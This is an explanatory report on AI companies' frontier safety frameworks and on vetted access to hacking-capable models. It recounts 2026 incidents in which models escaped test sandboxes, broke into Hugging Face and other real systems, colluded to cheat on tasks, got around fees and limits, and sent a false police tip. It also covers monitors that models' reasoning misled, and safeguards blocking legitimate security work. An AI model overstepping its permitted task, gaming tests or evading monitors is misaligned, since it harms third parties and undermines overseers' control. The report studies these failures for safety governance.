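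In September OpenAI said that safeguards for a model like Astra must cover two ways it could lead to severe harm. Malicious people might use it to attack hardened systems, so the model has to refuse them and the company has to catch those who keep trying. Astra might also take harmful actions that nobody requested, so OpenAI trains it to stay within its permitted task and uses monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop it. The second risk also exists inside the company, before any customer has access. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced both risks enough to release Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a smaller group.

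One finding about capability therefore triggered two quite different sets of protections. A model needs the same ability to break into a hardened system whether a criminal asks it to or it does so unasked. How much of each protection a company needs depends on how often criminals get past the model's refusals and how often the model oversteps, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

### From safety levels to named actors

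Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy, in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. A level initially meant both a class of models and the controls they required. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term to a group of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

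Since the February 2026 rewrite, the levels describe only the protections Anthropic already has in place, such as its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on weapons-related requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. Anthropic came to see a fixed list of controls as too rigid for future models, so it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which actors the argument must address.

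At the lower weapons threshold, the argument must cover individuals and fairly small teams. At the novel-weapons threshold, it must cover well-resourced attackers, who might steal the model as well as trick it. The policy suggests security at about the fourth level of a scale published by RAND, a research organisation. For automated research, the argument must also cover governments, the company's own leadership, and the model itself as a potential source of harm.

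This makes it easier to separate the sources of harm, because readers can learn who is dangerous from an argument about small teams of novices but not from a label like "Level 3". Who is dangerous affects how well a model needs to be protected from theft. Google DeepMind recommends less protection for a model that helps build weapons than for one that could automate AI research, partly because the attackers who would gain most from the weapons model are unlikely to be able to steal it. A single ranking by danger would probably have placed the weapons model at least as high as the other.

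The change also made the policy less binding. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would like outside bodies to decide.

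### How much the thresholds leave to judgement

Some of the thresholds may be too vague to determine whether a model has reached them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an AI safety forum, describes the High threshold for hacking as "pretty vague". OpenAI defines it partly by whether a model automates attacks, but a model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't make clear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse must provide.

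The same critique calls the Critical threshold for hacking "extremely high". Astra met that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework. A model can therefore reach a threshold that looked remote before the company has worked out what it will do.

According to the critique, misuse of models that stay on a company's servers is a fairly minor concern, because small incidents will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for fraud or ordinary hacking, but less so for an engineered pathogen, because the first successful misuse could itself be catastrophic.

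Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking is even less specific. A model meets it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, but the threshold doesn't specify the attacker or the amount of uplift. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the company's April update provides for earlier tracking of some risks and a higher security standard against misuse. The company's governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

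Anthropic has had similar trouble with automated research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It has since revised the threshold's definition more than once. A model now crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

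The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, the faster year would bring an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic clarified that AI could speed up research a great deal without meeting this test, if other forces slowed progress by as much. The company concedes that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

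Capability thresholds can be precise. Meta sets a number for its first round of hacking tests, which use simple puzzles such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If a model solves fewer than 75 per cent of the puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high risk and won't deploy it until it has faced harder, more realistic tests. The number makes the decision easier to check, but it doesn't help distinguish careless users from malicious ones, because the puzzles measure only what the model can do.

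### Where the careless user almost appears

A few passages come close to dealing with an ordinary user's mistake. At Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, for example, developers should show that users won't become significantly more likely to "cause catastrophic harm", which taken literally includes a student who releases a pathogen by accident. But Anthropic evidently has attackers in mind, because the capability is help with making and deploying weapons, and the suggested precautions are against jailbreaks and theft.

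OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology also covers a model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. That wording doesn't require malice. A laboratory that connected such a model to its machines and supervised it badly might accidentally cause a disaster. But in the accompanying description of the risk, OpenAI discusses the spread of the ability to create such threats and doesn't mention bad supervision.

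The user's competence does matter in OpenAI's protections against misaligned models. The 2025 framework suggests that a company could test its monitors by checking whether users "with the relevant level of expertise" understand a warning and act on it in time. Astra's safeguards partly depend on how users respond. When a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before Astra continues. A user who approves the action without reading it weakens the safeguard, even though the problem began with the model. In OpenAI's interface for developers, the task stops instead of pausing for review.

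The law covers accidents slightly more fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, and with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the same four categories as a template framework from METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's definition of chemical and biological risk includes "attacks or accidents".

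OpenAI also sets a much lower bar for harm in that document, which covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A careless user could plausibly cause that much harm, but is less likely to cause the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework. But the tiers for rating how dangerous a model is are nearly the same as before. The middle tier for biology still depends on whether a novice could create a known threat, and no tier measures how likely an honest novice is to make a terrible mistake. Judging by how OpenAI applies them, SB 53 and the EU code focus on malicious people and uncontrolled models, as the companies do, and cover accidents only briefly. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

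There is a reasonable case for leaving careless users out of capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have argued that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. A threshold written for malicious users may also identify models that are dangerous in careless hands, because a model needs the same ability to coach a novice through growing a deadly microbe whether the novice is a terrorist or a hobbyist. If the model refuses to help, it stops both.

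Safeguards against misuse can miss careless users when a company lifts a model's refusals for people it trusts. OpenAI's framework allows a company to rely on the claim that those with access won't use the model in a way that risks severe harm. Careless use could break that condition, but the measures OpenAI lists in support of the claim mostly establish who the users are and monitor what they do. Examples are identity checks, established customer relationships, usage limits and gradual release. The list doesn't include training or a test of competence. A researcher with a respectable employer and careless laboratory habits could pass every identity check and get the version of the model that no longer refuses.

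## Harm when nobody is malicious

OpenAI employees ran the test behind the best-known AI incident of 2026, so they would also have passed every identity check. When nobody intends harm, the practical question is whose care could have prevented it. The developer trains and tests the model. A business, usually called the deployer, may build it into a product or a job. The user gives it a task and decides whether to trust the result.

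### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Staff had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because a model that refuses a task looks less capable than it is.

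The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers to the tasks and take them. They also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team also noticed the unusual activity.

OpenAI's staff had asked the models to hack, but only inside the test. The models attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test, in order to cheat. No one had told them to do this, and OpenAI found no sign that they had any goal other than solving the tasks.

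Carter Musheno judges the humans more harshly in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Musheno cites a timeline in which models in training worked together to cheat on accidentally impossible tasks weeks before the break-in. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their way of communicating, and they later used it during the attack. If the timeline is right, OpenAI had a clear warning about its models' behaviour and treated it as a software bug.

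### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused part of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also just found that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

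OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new rules. Code written by a model must now run in stronger isolation. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that one break-in shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It used to monitor mainly the work it considered riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools.

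The monitoring uses simple detectors that constantly check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower systems, which examine its actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they should pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model this way takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running it. A company that spent $100 million running models under this system would spend about $20 million more on monitoring, which a rival could save by skipping it. OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

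OpenAI also built a new test based on the incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of them impossible, and added decoys so that a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of trials. Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately. The environment was simulated, the instructions told the models to develop attacks, and the usual safeguards could observe but not intervene, so the figures don't describe normal use.

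Astra is better at hacking than Sol and is the only one of the two that OpenAI has rated Critical. A capability threshold ranks Astra as more dangerous, yet it overstepped far less in this test.

A model that makes no attempt in 100 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, by a standard statistical rule. The hypothetical example above assumed one unauthorised action in ten million runs, and confirming a rate that low would take about 30 million trials without such an action.

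### Anthropic's tests and everyday work

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

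The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, a rate of roughly one such run in 70 million. But most of those runs probably had little opportunity to do this kind of damage. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its hacking tests, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the rate of unauthorised actions in the risk formula depends heavily on the task and on what the model can access.

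On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

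The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model sent, in which it claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but didn't mention forms.

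Anthropic took more than two months to notice that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that by then the tip was in the website's spam and had never reached investigators. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. More careful instructions would have mentioned forms, but a careful person following the instructions wouldn't have needed to be told.

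Bot Mutiny also describes a case from ordinary work. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Mythos 5 avoided a state agency's charge for database queries by using an access token it had found in the agency's public dashboard. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

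No capability threshold would have flagged the false tip, because Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model and almost anyone can fill in a web form. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, took exceptional hacking ability.

### Rules that require careful use

AI companies require care from well-meaning customers in their usage policies, which are separate from their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy covers businesses that use Claude to advise consumers or make decisions about them in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance. A qualified professional must review the output before anyone relies on it, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

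In 2023, the judge in a New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT had about 30 years' experience and said he hadn't realised that it could make up cases. His involvement would technically have satisfied a rule like OpenAI's, which requires a qualified professional to be involved. Such a rule helps only if the professional checks the work, and an AI company can rarely see whether that happened.

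Permission settings do a similar job for agents, models that carry out tasks using tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex let users choose which actions need their approval. This makes users partly responsible for what happens, but many can't judge whether a command is safe, and even those who can may tire of reading approval requests.

Developers have therefore begun to automate the approvals. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on the three break-ins it had studied in depth and found that it would have stopped two. OpenAI tested whether models respect a refusal from its own automatic reviewer. Each trial began just after the reviewer had blocked an action during an office task. The model could then stop, look for a safer method, try much the same thing again, or exploit a weak configuration to get past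 the reviewer, which Astra never tried to do.

A deployer also decides how much power to give the model. After simulated tests in 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* urged caution about putting models in roles with access to sensitive information and little human oversight. A business can follow that advice without knowing how a model works, by giving the model access to fewer files and having an employee approve its emails.

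The European Union's AI Act makes careful human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many of those used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must design the systems so that those people can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, and override or stop them.

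These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade federation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains the oversight duties.

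### Why these rules follow the use

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes one group of systems as those with a "high-risk use case". A novelist and a hospital can use the same model, and a drug interaction it invents is harmless in a novel but could injure a patient. American law can require a prescription for a drug because a drug has a few known uses. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a similar rule, and usually only the deployer or the user knows which one applies.

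A capability threshold could also increase protections against mistakes when less protection is needed. Frontier safety frameworks require stricter protections as a model becomes more capable, but a model that is better at medicine should make fewer medical mistakes, so each answer needs less checking.

A more accurate model doesn't guarantee less harm, because people may stop checking its answers. Suppose a model makes an error in one answer in 100, and a reviewer catches 95 per cent of the errors. One answer in 2,000 then gets through with an error. If a better model errs only once in 1,000 answers but the reviewer has stopped reading, twice as many errors get through. The deployer has to keep the reviewer attentive however capable the model is.

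The AI Act also uses capability, but in a different chapter, which places extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This division of labour is sensible because developers can measure what a model can do, while deployers know what they are using it for.

Agents complicate the division because a task that looks harmless at first can include a harmful step that rules based on use don't cover. Neither the researcher's statistics project nor Haiku's example tasks would obviously count as high-risk under the Act, and no usage policy would have required a professional to review them.

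### A failure of care or a separate category

In nearly every one of these cases, a person could have been more careful. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded a "failure of operational security", saying it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It believes the break-ins wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI likewise believes the customer safeguards it had at the time, which staff had left off for the test, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

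Anthropic's new requirements for outside testers resemble a laboratory's safety manual. Before each evaluation, testers must verify that the test environment is isolated, confirm that the task is solvable in principle, and have a monitor that can end the run. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds the second statement is false still has no instruction to stay offline.

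Careless training can also affect how the model itself behaves. During an overhaul that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings. To see what such faults do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its confinement and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. So one can see a tendency to overstep as a training defect that a more careful developer would at least have reduced.

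The case for a separate category starts with the fact that models behave differently under the same level of human care. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario in which Mythos 5 had published the harmful package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

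The models also responded differently to evidence. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued the attack much less often. Mythos 5 mostly continued when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' "recklessness" and "biased reasoning" were also to blame.

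Supervising a model also differs from supervising other dangerous equipment because the model's output can mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, tested on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, missed the danger because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic's testing partner, had cut its models off from direct internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw that no routine check would have found.

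The second case is stronger for deciding who gets access, though the first is often right about blame. A developer that ignores warnings should be held responsible for the result. But training the developer's customers would barely reduce these incidents, because the researcher with the statistics project had done nothing wrong. CSIS also treats capability and misalignment separately, because a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both.

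Users' care matters more when a company removes other safeguards. Anthropic is preparing guidance, similar to its rules for testers, for organisations it gives access to Mythos 5, because their version has the fewest barriers to stop the model when it oversteps.

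## How vetted access to AI models works

Before a company lifts a model's safeguards for an applicant, it has to decide whether to trust them. It can check whether the applicant is honest, competent, and able to prevent other people from getting access to the model. The evidence it asks for shows which of these it worries about most.

Anthropic sets out its requirements in *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide it revised on 6 October 2026. Until then, it had run two schemes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the Mythos models, and an older verification programme let vetted security teams use Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's other main models, with weaker safeguards. The new programme combines the two, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

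It has three tiers. Everyone who is approved gets the same models, including the latest Mythos, and the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Attacking systems with permission, and writing the tools to do it | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
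| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The programme forbids some things in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It changes only the hacking safeguards, so a power company's security team with Specialized Access faces the same biology filters as anyone else.

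### An application from start to finish

Suppose a large retailer employs a red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. To get Red Team Access, one of the retailer's account administrators applies for the whole company. She proves her identity with a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. She also gives the retailer's legal name, address and registration number, and describes what the team does and how it will use Claude.

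The retailer must then show that it has a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for information security) or a scheme that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders to report flaws. It must also name the team and its leader, give a rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To show that the team is skilled, it can provide professional certifications, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

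The retailer must also attest to a list of security controls. Staff need a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical key that won't work on a fake website. The secret keys that let software use the model must change at least every seven days. The team must work from company accounts and devices with limited outgoing network connections, and its members must have passed background checks. The retailer vouches for these controls itself, so this part of the vetting depends on its honesty and record-keeping.

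An applicant for the Specialized tier must show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems or the networks that move money between banks. It must also list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to the Defense tier.

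If the retailer already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while Anthropic considers the rest of its request. If Anthropic turns it down, the retailer can reapply after seven days. After approval, the administrator still has to assign access to members of the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75. If the retailer exceeds the limit, all its users lose access until it is back within it.

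Once it approves users, Anthropic by default keeps records of what they do and has people review the cases its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support that human review, so most customers there can't join. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove an organisation that offers the model to its own customers without getting separate approval.

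### What each requirement screens for

Most of these requirements bear mainly on one worry, though a few do double duty.

| Requirement | What it mainly screens for | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and, for organisations, registration details | Malice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Background checks on staff | Malice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint review with the US government | Probably malice | No | No | Yes |
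| Certifications, accreditation or past results | Competence | No | Yes | Case by case |
| Permission for tests | Competence and lawful use | No | Yes, for in-house and government teams | Must show authority to test critical systems |
| Secure login and frequent changes of keys | Theft | Yes | Stricter | Same as Red Team |
| Company devices and limits on outgoing connections | Theft | No | Yes | Yes, plus single sign-on and protection against malicious software |
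| Stored records and monitoring | Misuse after approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the Defense tier, Anthropic mostly asks who the applicant is and what they do, so an honest but clumsy analyst could be approved. This check suits a technology that is safe unless used maliciously. Anthropic formally requires competence only for the Red Team tier, where the model will help write working attacks and a mistake could bring down a live system.

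The evidence of skill that applicants provide probably does more to show that they are a real security team than that they are a careful one. An established testing firm needs only one of four proofs, such as a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A credit shows that somebody at the firm found a flaw and that it was reported, but it is little evidence of how the firm behaves on a client's network. The OSCP, one of the certifications that Anthropic accepts, tests whether a candidate can break into practice machines, which a talented criminal could also do. A tester can also hold every certification Anthropic accepts without having supervised an AI agent.

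The requirement to get permission in advance comes closest to a rule about care, because someone who knows the system has to think about the test before it starts. Permission also separates a legitimate test from a crime.

A determined state could still get past much of this vetting. A small testing firm without any of the four proofs can apply if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can produce a client reference or a redacted report. An intelligence service could set up a firm that meets all these criteria. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve every firm that does, and its reviewers may well notice a front company, but the US government is guaranteed to help them only in the top tier.

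The controls against theft matter because someone who steals an approved account gets access without being vetted. If keys change every week, a stolen one stops working within seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the Defense tier will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys, which suggests that Anthropic thinks its largest group of approved users is too easy to steal from. The caps of 75 and 25 limit both the number of accounts worth stealing and the number of insiders who might turn out to be malicious.

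### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) called the pilot an "identity and trust-based framework" and explained that judging each request wasn't enough, because defenders and attackers may ask for the same thing. Approved users still weren't allowed to use the models to steal data, create malicious software or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests.

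By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. In August it reorganised the scheme under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised hacking models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often its models complied with requests for advanced attacks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them. With Blue access, the figure was 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

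Blue access makes so little difference because it removes only the filters around Sol, and Sol itself still refuses. A malicious person who got Blue access would gain little on this test. They might gain more elsewhere, because Blue also covers finding new flaws, which attackers need to do too.

OpenAI rates both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High for hacking under its capability thresholds, but below Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model, is not always better at hacking. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, but Sol did best on a harder one under the standard limits. However, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 60 times as many of the attack requests as Sol. For these two models, the danger to the public depends much more on which requests they carry out, which the threshold doesn't measure, than on any difference in ability.

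Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. It also turns off password login on their accounts. These measures protect accounts from theft, but OpenAI warns that anyone who loses their keys and recovery codes may never get the account back. Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions, and the newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

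Besides identity, risk and intended use, OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which Anthropic's checklist for the lower tiers doesn't directly include. OpenAI might therefore approve one researcher and reject another who is equally honest and skilled, because the first looks after more widely used software. Considering how much good an applicant could do makes sense if places are scarce or each approval carries some risk, but it gives OpenAI a lot of discretion.

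Reduced refusals are off by default, and in the Codex app the user has to turn them on with a switch. The switch makes people less likely to use the less restricted model accidentally for ordinary work, but it does not prevent malicious use.

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse. Identity checks cannot prevent a model from taking unauthorised actions, so other measures target that risk. In August, OpenAI began steering Daybreak customers who use Codex away from a mode with full access and towards one that reviews risky actions before they run. It also advised them to isolate the model from sensitive systems and to specify exactly what it may touch. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber in November and says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

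### Choosing the first users

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself instead of using an open application process of this kind. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

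In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They had to meet its security requirements, but their common trait was how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and it wanted the most important software repaired before that happened.

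The head start helped uncover software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old one that let an attacker remotely crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Claims Journal reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of only some partners. Glasswing's members are now moving to the Specialized tier.

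Companies stage other releases too. OpenAI has a vetted-access model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, and Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model a limited release. A company doesn't always make the choice alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the model went first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

### What everyone else gets

The public can use most of the same models with the safeguards on. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". People can still use these models to review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts.

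Anthropic has reason to expect abuse. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans.

The safeguards have to withstand people who try to trick them. SecurityWeek reported that by the time Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, testers in a bug bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on almost any forbidden request.

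OpenAI found that Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell nearly fivefold. But Astra's refusal rate would still be poor protection against an attacker who could make a hundred attempts unnoticed, so OpenAI also adds filters outside the model and looks for patterns across a user's conversations.

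These percentages don't measure how often Astra refuses honest users. The test consists of forbidden requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

OpenAI also vets some users who never applied for special access. According to its safety overview, if OpenAI flags a user as potentially high risk, Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. Most users keep the normal limits. This approach burdens honest users less than making everyone prove their identity, but a user OpenAI wrongly flags may not know why the model has become less helpful.

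Another option is to give people a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer a model directly. In Claude Security, a product for business customers, Mythos 5 scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask it for an attack, and a person has to approve each repair.

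This reduces the risk from both careless and malicious users, since neither can direct the model at a new target. It's also much cheaper than checking everyone's background. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, which is presumably why the product is for scanning code the customer owns. Anthropic is also letting security companies build Mythos into their own tools on similar terms, and OpenAI's partner programme lets approved firms put its hacking models into their products and services.

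### Blocked work and slow reviews

Safeguards can interrupt people they aren't meant to stop. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026), a German security researcher who reports the flaws he finds, says Opus 5.5 broke off an answer in September and handed the conversation to an older, weaker model, although he hadn't planned any offensive security work. The same thing had happened several times while he was tracking down a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something he never typed may have triggered them.

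He applied to the verification programme with his identity card, a description of his work, and links to his blog and public profiles, and got access. He still thinks the restriction is right, and writes that he would have been more worried without a barrier.

The October revision seems to have narrowed what someone in his position can get. When he applied, the portal listed basic penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses), red teaming and bug bounties among the programme's uses. Individuals can now apply only for the Defense tier, while penetration testing and red teaming are only in the tiers for organisations. In return, individuals get access to Mythos. A freelance tester who needs to write working attacks would have to set up or join a firm.

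Anthropic tells approved users that they may still meet refusals for permitted work while it refines its safeguards. In an older help page, Anthropic also said that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and was working to reduce both problems. If wrongful refusals are frequent enough, they can cancel out the benefits of vetting, as in the invented example above.

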